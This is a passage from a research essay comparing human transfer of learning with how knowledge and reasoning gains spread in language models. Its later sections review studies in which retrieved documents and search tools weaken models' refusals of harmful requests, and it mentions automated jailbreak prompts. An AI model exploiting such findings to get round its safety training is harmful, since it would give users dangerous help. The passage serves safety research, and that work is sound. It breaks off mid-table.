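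A useful analogy can also narrow the range of solutions people consider. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 28% of the students who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of those who had read the fortress story did. They apparently didn't look for other solutions because the story had already given them a good one.

Transfer can depend on details such as ink and typeface, which shows why "near" and "far" are vague terms. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), replaced them with nine dimensions. Three describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. Six describe the context: the subject matter, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality, such as writing or speech.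 In these terms, the hint in the tumour experiment reduced the demand on memory but did not change the difference in subject matter between medicine and warfare. Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single number for the size of far transfer would be misguided.

Researchers on "brain training" have nonetheless produced such numbers, because their programmes promise something very general. Training a basic faculty such as working memory should, on this view, improve everything that depends on it. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined existing meta-analyses in a *second-order* meta-analysis, covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants. They measured each effect in standard deviations:

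g = [(trained after − trained before) − (control after − control before)] / SD before

(They also applied a small correction for sample size.) If the trained group gains 6 points, the control group gains 3 and the standard deviation is 15, then g is 0.2.

Two things can inflate g. People may do better because they expect the training to work, so Sala and colleagues ran a separate analysis of studies whose control group also did something demanding. Small studies with disappointing results also tend to stay unpublished. To correct for this, the researchers mainly looked at how effects shrink as studies get more precise, and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. The results for working-memory training, tested on other memory tasks, were:

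| Group | g before correction | g after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Adults | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Near transfer therefore remained after correction. Far transfer, such as to reasoning and language, was small or absent before correction and zero after it. The far-transfer result also held for video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games with physical exercise, with no sign of real differences between programmes or age groups. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) likewise found effects close to zero on far-transfer tests in 50 studies of that commercial programme. Sala and colleagues note that the typical experiment had about 20 people per group, while reliably detecting an effect of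 0.30 takes about 175. Most of the exciting early results were probably false positives.

They also call the failure of skills to generalize an "invariant of human cognition". That is too strong, because ordinary schooling raises intelligence scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple correlation would not show that schooling raised their scores. To address this, the studies compared people who had scored equally well when younger, used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and after the school-entry cut-off date. Each additional year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the method. The gains appeared on every broad type of mental test and lasted into old age.

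An IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation, so a year of school raises scores by about 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations, compared with zero for brain training. The difference may partly be due to time, since a school year is many times longer than a training programme. The shared-elements theory may also explain some of it. School teaches vocabulary, arithmetic, classification and the habit of taking abstract questions seriously, and intelligence tests draw on all of them. An exercise in remembering the positions of squares has much less in common with those tests. An earlier study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, supports this explanation. It compared the test scores of about 1,100 Scots at age 11 and around age 70, and the data best fitted a model in which education improved particular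 skills directly, without changing general ability. If so, schooling produces broad gains by teaching many things, rather than one thing that transfers to everything else.

### Does knowledge change conduct?

Ethics professors know a great deal about moral arguments. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. They also measured some of these behaviours directly. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues but didn't behave clearly better on any. For example, 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal,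 not much lower than the 45% among professors outside philosophy.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors: A Replication-Extension in German-Speaking Countries*. They got much the same result, except that the ethicists there did report eating less meat.

These people chose to become ethicists, though. Those who worry about their own conduct may choose the field and then improve, or the field may attract people who enjoy arguing. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* by assigning 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of purchases with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other. Moral teaching can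 therefore change behaviour, at least on the topic taught and in the short run, though these students were given more than neutral information, since they read an argument against eating meat and discussed it in class. Professors who have known the arguments for decades may have got used to ignoring them.

### Predictions for AI

If models resemble people, a knowledge gain should improve performance mainly on its own subject. This supports the prediction that such gains stay local, but local gains can still be harmful. When children recalled the football story, low-aptitude experts did better than high-aptitude novices. By analogy, a weak model with the right documents could be more useful for a dangerous task in one field than a stronger model without them. A developer who uses a model's general ability to decide how carefully to test it would overlook this risk.

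Safety training, like other learning, has to transfer to new situations. The shared-elements theory implies that a model will refuse new requests to the extent that they resemble the requests in its training. Added knowledge can let a model answer harmful requests that bear little resemblance to those, which supports the prediction that knowledge will extend a model's abilities beyond what its safety training covers. The physics experiment suggests an opposite effect. The undergraduates who sorted problems by the objects in them resemble a model that refuses any question containing the word "poison" but misses a disguised one. Knowledge of physics let the doctoral students see past these surface features, so a model that learns more chemistry might get better at recognizing dangerous chemistry requests. To find out which effect is larger, a study would need to test both new and disguised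 harmful requests.

Gick and Holyoak's students had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it until someone told them to look for it. A model that becomes less safe after an addition might likewise still have its safety training but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar input. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence reminding the model that its usual rules may apply. If refusals return, the model was probably failing to access its training; otherwise, the training itself may have suffered. More reasoning could have a similar effect to a reminder, by giving the model a chance to recall a rule.

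If the brain-training results carry over to models, practice on one kind of reasoning problem should mostly help with that kind. Researchers can measure directly whether training a model on mathematics follows this pattern. The research on ethicists suggests that teaching a model about values will change its answers to moral questions more than its actions, which is another reason to test its actions.

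Barnett and Ceci's context dimensions also give a more precise way to say how far a safety result has to travel. Applied to a language model, they might look like this:

| Dimension | Close to the safety test | Far from the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another question about toxins | A question about financial fraud |
| Place | The same chat window | A company's live servers |
| Time | The next reply | Hundreds of steps into a task |
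| Purpose | Another test | Paid work with a deadline |
| Social setting | One user | A team of other AI agents |
| Modality | Written answers | Images or tool calls |

### Where the analogy fails

Knowledge helps human experts in large part by getting them around a very small short-term memory. A language model doesn't have the same limit. It can copy a random chess position written out in its input, and it can consult a long document without first learning to chunk it. Knowledge may therefore help models for different reasons than it helps people, and the size of an effect in people is no guide to its size in models.

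Transfer distance is also harder to judge for models than for people. Ericsson and Chase knew that Faloon had practised digits and not letters, but a model has trained on so much text that a supposedly far task may closely resemble something it has already seen. The tumour puzzle, for instance, appears in many psychology books, so solving it doesn't show that a model can reason by analogy.

The most important difference for safety is that human experts gain expertise without having their values retrained. Nobody tested whether 230 hours of practice with digits had made Faloon less honest, because there was no reason to expect it. In a model, knowledge, skills and safety training all depend on the same weights, and further training can change any of them. O'Brien's team weakened one safeguard by training on harmless Wikipedia text, while reading an encyclopedia seems unlikely to have a similar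 effect on a person. The human studies measure how far improvement spreads. Even if improvement in a model were just as local, further training might still damage safety behavior outside the area being trained.

The comparison with human experts works better for retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. Giving a model a new document is something like giving a chemist a new reference book, which doesn't change her scruples. But a chemist who finds an order printed in the book knows it didn't come from her employer, while a model can mistake an order in a document for an instruction it should follow.

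## Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately in language models

Psychologists mostly have to infer people's knowledge and reasoning from patterns in test scores. Researchers who study language models can apply the same statistics to thousands of models. They can also test one model under different conditions, or train one copy of it in chemistry and another in logic and compare the two.

### Correlations across models

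*Factor analysis* explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Suppose that three tests all correlate with each other at 0.64 (the numbers are invented). A single factor can account for this if each test has a *loading* of 0.8, meaning that it correlates at 0.8 with the factor. The predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

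The factor also accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in each test. If we add three more tests that correlate with each other at 0.64 but with the first three at only 0.1, no single factor can reproduce both correlations, so the analysis needs two. If the original tests require recalling facts and the new ones require making deductions, a researcher might name the factors "knowledge" and "reasoning", but those names would be the researcher's interpretation of the tests rather than a mathematical result.

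Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found only one factor when they analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. That factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

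That factor reflects only the abilities that standard benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, a set of picture puzzles that is a classic test of fluid intelligence in people. Scores on the puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had both scores.

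Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, separated general ability from what is specific to each benchmark, using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. In their analysis, each model has a general ability g and a further ability s for each benchmark, which covers whatever the benchmark's questions have in common beyond g. The chance of a correct answer is

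P(correct) = σ(a·g + c·s − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a and c measure how much the question depends on each ability, and σ converts any number into a probability. They then estimated how much each ability rises when a model has ten times as many weights, allowing for differences in how developers tuned the models and who submitted them.

| Ability | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability of the estimate (0 to 1) |
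|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Model size therefore predicts a knowledge factor fairly strongly but barely predicts the factors for GPQA and BBH. Hardy and colleagues suggest that knowledge grows with scale while complex reasoning gets diminishing returns. I am more cautious, because any reasoning skill that helps on all six benchmarks counts as general ability, which rises fastest of all. BBH also consists of 23 very different tasks, which may have little in common beyond general ability, and GPQA requires considerable scientific knowledge. A safer conclusion is that larger models are better at nearly everything and also have some extra knowledge.

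 Nobody enlarges a model after testing its safety, either, so the finding compares different models and doesn't describe a change to a base system.

### Why one factor doesn't mean one ability

If a company trains each new model on more text and gives it more reasoning training, knowledge and reasoning will rise together across its models. A factor analysis will then find one strong factor, even if the two are entirely separate inside each model. Giving one of those models a document could still raise its knowledge without changing its reasoning. A correlation across models reflects how companies build them, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing a single model.

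Model size is an obvious common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the factors in such studies are often proxies for size, a problem with no equivalent in human populations. When Kearns included size in the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared.

Release date also makes benchmark scores rise together, because later models tend to be better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied a method closely related to factor analysis to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. A single component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend over time. That share is still large, but models also share training text and companies tune them for the same well-known benchmarks, which may explain part of it.

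The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. This drop would be expected if developers had started to improve reasoning more than knowledge, but four models are too few to establish it. Krakauer also found that after removing the general component, most benchmarks correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. That average is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because with five benchmarks that contribute about equally, removing the shared component forces the average to be near −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59.

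### Separating the two within one model

A more direct method is to test the same model with and without reasoning. In the fast-and-slow comparison of 15 models, Yang and colleagues also split the reasoning gain into two parts, because reasoning corrects some wrong first answers and spoils some right ones:

reasoning gain = (share wrong at first × correction rate) − (share right at first × spoiling rate)

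Phi 14B answered 78.1% of exam questions correctly when it responded immediately. Reasoning corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right answers wrong, which raised its score by about 6 percentage points (21.9 × 0.467 − 78.1 × 0.054). In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, reasoning made more right answers wrong than it corrected, and the score fell by 3.9 points.

In the Llama family, the spoiling rate fell from 52.6% in the smallest model to 7.2% in the largest, while the correction rate rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%. Larger models mainly get better at keeping correct answers. Immediate accuracy improves more with size than the reasoning gain does, which fits the result for MMLU-Pro, but this is partly because better recall leaves fewer errors for reasoning to correct. The largest Llama model's immediate answers were right 81.1% of the time, so reasoning could add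 at most 18.9 points. The correction rate is therefore a fairer way to compare models than the reasoning gain.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. A task is closer to the knowledge end if the model can use recalled information almost unchanged, and closer to the reasoning end if it has to calculate, compare, infer or keep track of something. They sorted 24 benchmarks by this criterion and tested 16 models. Prompting for a chain of thought raised the average reasoning score in 14 of the 16 models, but raised the average knowledge score in only 9, close to what chance would produce.

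They also looked for differences inside the models. One candidate was the share of internal values close to zero in the network's early layers, which varied a good deal between benchmarks. But when the researchers ended every question with the same word, "Answer:", most of the original ordering of the benchmarks disappeared. An internal measurement can therefore reflect the form of the prompt. That is a reason to be careful with claims based on such measurements, including Yang and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge sits in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones.

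Another measurement, by Wang and colleagues, held up better. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before the model started writing. The classifier worked well on two sets of factual science questions. On a logic set and a mathematics set, it barely beat always guessing the most common option in two of the three models, and did somewhat better in the third. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt formats. This suggests that a model has often computed a factual answer before it starts writing, but still has to compute an answer that requires reasoning. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed.

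Even a score on a reasoning benchmark can depend on recognizing the correct option. When Wang and colleagues replaced that option with "none of the above", accuracy on the science questions dropped sharply in every model they tried, and most models also did much worse in mathematics. A model that had worked out the answer itself should have noticed it was missing. Writing a chain of thought reduced the problem in some models but didn't remove it.

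### Moving away from the training data

Another approach is to keep the rules of a task the same and make its content less familiar. Chase and Simon did this with chess masters by placing the pieces at random. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did something similar with language models, asking for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds:

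- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Near positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and didn't appear in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The table gives the share of illegal moves by two models of the time, at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Familiar | Near | Random |
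|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The count of illegal moves includes moves in unreadable notation, which made up 14.4% of Claude's answers but under 1% of Gemini's, so Gemini's figures are more reliable. Illegal moves are better evidence than weak ones because random positions may be harder to play well, but the rules for how pieces move are the same in every position.

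More reasoning helped in all three kinds of position. *Centipawn loss* measures how much a move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones, although it wrote about five times as much text per random position. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. But their figures imply that the average loss fell from about 850 to 299 in random positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones, so in absolute terms reasoning helped most where the model had the least memorized knowledge to use. Whether reasoning makes up for missing knowledge depends on whether one compares percentages or absolute differences.

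If Soares is right, a model should stay competent in some unfamiliar situations where it no longer follows a rule. In chess, however, competence and rule-following failed together. Even when Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, the GPT models without extended reasoning played random positions no better than a program choosing legal moves at random. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a fixed rule almost perfectly on familiar inputs and break it half the time on unfamiliar ones. A safety rule could fail in the same way, although there is an exact procedure for checking whether a chess move is legal and no one has one for checking whether a request is harmful.

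### How far a gain spreads

In people, brain training produced no far transfer. To measure transfer in models, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, defined a *Transferability Index*. For a group of benchmarks, let R be the score on each one. The group's relative gain is

ΔR = average of (R after training − R before) / R before

The index compares the gain in some other group with the gain in mathematics:

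TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

A positive value means that the other group improved too, and a negative value means that it got worse.

Huan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT and another with RL, using the same mathematics questions. The SFT copy trained on correct worked solutions by a larger model, while RL rewarded correct final answers. They then tested both copies on four benchmarks that need little reasoning, covering conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and recognizing made-up claims.

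With RL, the average relative gain was 176% in mathematics and 52% on the four other benchmarks, so the index was 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = +29.3. With SFT, mathematics scores rose by 157% but scores on the other benchmarks fell by 65%, so the index was −41.2. Among more than 20 existing models, those trained with RL also transferred their gains more consistently than those trained with SFT.

RL's index of +29.3 comes mostly from a single conversation benchmark, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that benchmark, the index for RL drops to about +5, while the index for SFT is still about −37. The evidence that SFT did damage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RL's benefits spread beyond mathematics. The index also becomes extreme when the gain in mathematics is small. Another SFT copy, which learned from solutions without extended reasoning, scored −250.2 because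 it improved by only 18% in mathematics, even though its average loss on the other benchmarks was smaller, at 45%.

It is also unclear how much the SFT models forgot. On the benchmark of made-up claims, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Such tests usually ask for a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the expected form, which is different from losing knowledge.

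In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same mathematics data and a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. RL improved both models' mathematics, but on many other tasks Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions. RL could also cause forgetting, and SFT sometimes transferred well. On a hard set of science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT beat those trained with RL.

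They explain these conflicting results by treating a solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution:

P(strategy and answer) = P(strategy) × P(answer given strategy)

In their mathematical account, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps the model's earlier preferences among them. SFT strengthens only the strategies in the examples. Suppose a model has three strategies, that A and B both work on the training questions, and that every SFT example uses A. If these preferences carry over fully to a new task, the account predicts the following (the starting numbers are invented):

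| Strategy | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

On a new task that needs B, RL helps and SFT hurts. On a task that needs C, both hurt. The same training can therefore help one model and harm another if they tended to use different strategies beforehand. This difference also explains why SFT harmed Gemma more broadly, since the examples came from a larger Qwen model whose strategies suited Qwen better than Gemma.

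Some of the evidence fits this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies that Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. RL may have made rare strategies more common, or it may have produced new ones, which the account doesn't cover. The proofs also assume a much simpler system than a real language model, and nobody can yet use them to predict what a particular model will forget. If the account is roughly right, training that improves reasoning can remove useful habits without damaging any knowledge. Those habits could include checking whether a request is harmful, and experiments on reasoning training can test directly whether that one is lost.

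### Training method or kind of gain?

Developers usually add knowledge with SFT and improve reasoning with RL. If one model becomes less safe after SFT on medical texts and another stays safe after RL on mathematics, the difference could come from the kind of gain or from the training method. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, both main copies made large reasoning gains on the same questions, yet one copy's index was +29.3 and the other's was −41.2. A difference that large can therefore arise even when the kind of gain is the same.

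Separating the two requires using both methods on both kinds of material. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) came close by training 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and RL separately, in both medicine and mathematics. It divided each answer into steps and scored them in two ways. The *knowledge index* is the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks. *Information gain* is how much the average step reduces another model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

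| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge index, medicine | 49.7 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Information gain, medicine | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Information gain, mathematics | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

RL improved the model's medical knowledge about three-quarters as much as SFT did. The researchers attribute RL's gain to the model learning to leave out wrong or irrelevant facts. This explanation is consistent with the recall experiments in which RL made stored facts easier to produce.

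SFT lowered information gain in both subjects, so the method seems to matter more than the subject for this measure. The drop may exaggerate the harm to reasoning because SFT made answers longer, and redundant steps lower the average even if the argument is sound. An untrained Qwen model also judged uncertainty, and it might score text resembling its own more favourably. In mathematics, SFT still raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.9%, while RL raised it to 61.7%.

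To run the corresponding experiment for safety, researchers would teach the same medical facts by SFT and by RL, teach the same reasoning skill by both methods, and stop training all four models at an equal gain in capability. If the two SFT models became less safe and the two RL models didn't, the training method would be responsible. If safety differed between the two knowledge models and the two reasoning models, the kind of gain would be responsible. The experiment would need several base models because Cheng and colleagues found opposite effects in Qwen and Gemma. Retrieval and longer thinking avoid the confound with training method, since neither changes the weights.

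### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety scores have a similar problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a single general capability score, based on the main component of its benchmark scores, and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many safety benchmarks, including questions about ethics and common misconceptions, closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

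A knowledge gain could raise one safety score and lower another without changing what the model is willing to do. A model that learns more biology may correct more medical myths and also answer more questions about dangerous pathogens. A model can score as safe on the pathogen questions because it doesn't know the answers, even if it would be willing to give them.

Like the general factor, these correlations come from comparing different models. Developers of more capable models may also put more work into safety training, so the correlations don't show that making a given model more capable will raise its score on ethics questions.

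More recent evidence on instruction following suggests that trained tendencies can vary separately from capability. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for general ability, model size had almost no effect on how well models followed instructions, while tuning had a large one. The kind of tuning most strongly associated with better instruction following was also associated with lower scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, though the estimate for MuSR was much less reliable. Developers train instruction following, as they do refusal, and a general capability score would have missed most of the differences between models in this behaviour. But following instructions isn't the same as being safe, and the two can conflict when the instruction is harmful.

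## Experiments that give a model documents at answer time

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights, so it is the cleanest available test of a knowledge gain. Most earlier research on retrieval safety studied attackers who plant malicious documents. The experiments below mostly use untampered documents, such as ordinary Wikipedia articles.

### From question to answer

A basic RAG system works in four steps:

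1. The operator splits a collection of text into short documents, such as single paragraphs, and indexes them.
2. When a user asks a question, a program called the retriever scores the documents for relevance and picks the best few. One classic method, BM25, looks for words that the question and the document share and gives more weight to rare words.
3. The software joins an instruction, the chosen documents and the question into one input.
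4. The model reads this input and writes an answer.

In symbols, the answers with and without documents are

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

r = G(i′ ⊕ q)

Here G is the model, q is the question, D is the set of documents, i and i′ are the instructions, r is the response, and ⊕ means joining pieces of text. The two instructions differ because the first usually tells the model to base its answer on the documents. Even this simple comparison therefore changes both the documents and the instruction, and a drop in safety could come from either.

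### Harmless documents, harmful answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents. For each question, BM25 retrieved five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which was split into about 20 million paragraphs. They assumed that a model should decline every question, with or without documents, and used another model to judge whether each answer was safe.

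Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe responses much more often with documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 unsafe answers to more than 500. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of the researchers' 16 categories of harm without documents and all 16 with them.

The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information. To check, An and colleagues had two models judge the documents, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges flagged the same document in it. By this measure 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe sets, which together give the overall rate:

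0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

About four-fifths of the model's unsafe answers therefore came after it was given documents that contained nothing harmful. The table shows the same figures for six of the models. The last column is the weighted average, calculated the same way.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
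| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The last three models are exceptions, for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safe and was still good at using documents. It scored 77.8%, the highest of the eleven models, on a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Gemma-7B scored only 42.5% on those questions and declined 22.2% of them, often saying wrongly that the documents had no relevant information. Its low unsafe-response rate is probably due more to poor use of the documents than to recognising unsafe requests. Zephyr has had most of its safety training removed, so the documents had little of that training's effect left to weaken.

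Some of the gap between safe and unsafe documents (7.9% versus 31.5%) may come from the questions rather than the documents. Most of the unsafe sets came up for questions about malicious software, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest areas without any documents. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that asks the same question with different documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which safe documents led to unsafe answers, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model used a document's information for a new purpose. For example, one document explained why people deny climate change and how to respond, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own memory, even though it had been instructed to use only the documents.

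The second pattern is surprising because Llama-3-8B normally follows that instruction. When the researchers gave it harmless questions with irrelevant documents, it answered only 0.3% of them correctly, so it was hardly using its memory. An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents make a harmful question look like an ordinary summarizing task, which the model's safety training didn't cover. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on whatever it knows. If this is right, the documents mostly made the model more willing to answer, since it already had the harmful information.

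This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It didn't test the harmful questions with irrelevant documents, so the cause could have been the instruction to answer from documents or the longer input. The instruction's exact wording doesn't seem to matter much, because the results were nearly the same when it also allowed the model to use its own knowledge. The list of harms is also broad. It includes personalized financial advice, which a company that supplies its model with financial documents may want.

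In a second kind of safety test, An et al. used automated methods to find attack prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents. Most of these prompts failed once the model had documents. Testing a model without documents can therefore overstate some risks as well as understate others.

### Agents that search for themselves

In the basic design, every question comes with documents, whether or not the model needs them. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that decide when to search. They built one agent that searches Wikipedia and two that search the web, and ran them on four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. Two tests concerned social bias and two concerned harmful requests.

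The search tools added knowledge. On a five-point scale, the quality of Llama 3.2's answers to factual questions rose from 2.15 to 2.95 with Wikipedia, and from 3.30 to 3.68 on a different set of questions with the better of the two web agents. All five models also refused less often. The average refusal rate of the four open models fell from 97% to 79% on the first harm test with the Wikipedia agent, and from 87% to 62% on the second.

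Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. They write in their abstract that agents built on safety-trained models often "behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". The refusal rates only partly support this. The table compares these agents with the uncensored models on BBQ, a test of bias, and on the first harm test.

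| Model | BBQ: base | BBQ: refusals removed | BBQ: Wikipedia agent | Harm: base | Harm: refusals removed | Harm: Wikipedia agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 13% | 79% | 96% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 74% | 50% | 98% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 75% | 52% | 98% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 93% | 84% | 95% | 47% | 81% |

Four models, three agents and two tests of each kind give 24 comparisons for bias and 24 for harm. The agent refused less often than the uncensored model in 14 of the bias comparisons and none of the harm comparisons. Ratings of how harmful the answers were show nearly the same pattern. On the harm tests, only two agents, both based on Mistral, gave answers rated more harmful than the uncensored model's, and the difference was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

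Scoring below the uncensored version of Mistral on BBQ also isn't a sign of unusual danger. Many BBQ questions invite the model to guess from a stereotype when the facts given don't settle the answer, and a good model declines to guess. Removing refusals barely changed how often Mistral declined to guess (95% to 93%). Overall, search weakened refusals substantially, but on harmful requests it did less damage than deliberately removing them.

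Yu and colleagues also ran a test close to the reminder test that Gick and Holyoak's work on hints suggested, instructing the agents to consider ethical and safety problems before searching and to check their answers afterwards. For the four open models with Wikipedia, about half of the lost refusals returned on each harm test. On the first test, Llama 3.2 recovered almost completely, from 86% to 97%, while GPT-4o-mini got worse, from 85% to 76%. Much of the safety training therefore seems to have been intact. But the researchers did not give the same reminder to the models without search, so some of the recovery may be extra caution unrelated to documents.

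Yu and colleagues also investigated what about retrieval causes the drop. A single document caused most of it in Llama 3.2, and fetching more documents over several rounds made it only slightly worse. Improving the search did not worsen the drop, even though the share of relevant documents found on a separate fact-checking test rose from 17% to 50%. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text destabilizes a model, almost regardless of its content.

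That claim goes further than the evidence. The experiments varied how much the agent read and how good its searches were, but never gave it documents on an unrelated topic. The agents also had instructions to search and report, and those instructions alone could distract a model from safety. *SafeSearch* (2025) gives a reason to think that the documents themselves matter. One safe model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it ran as a search agent, and plain RAG, which always adds documents, was usually less safe than an agent that could choose not to search.

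### Random, related and answer-bearing documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran the missing comparison. They used no retriever, and chose the documents for each question themselves. Each of 346 harmful questions appeared in four conditions:

- The model received no documents.
- It received one Wikipedia article that contained the answer.
- It received articles, usually three, on the same topic but without the answer.
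- It received random articles, usually three, on harmless topics such as gardening.

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They counted a response as accurate if it gave the specific information the question asked for. They measured harm separately, by a majority vote of three judge models. The table shows accuracy on the harmful questions, where higher accuracy is worse for safety.

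| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
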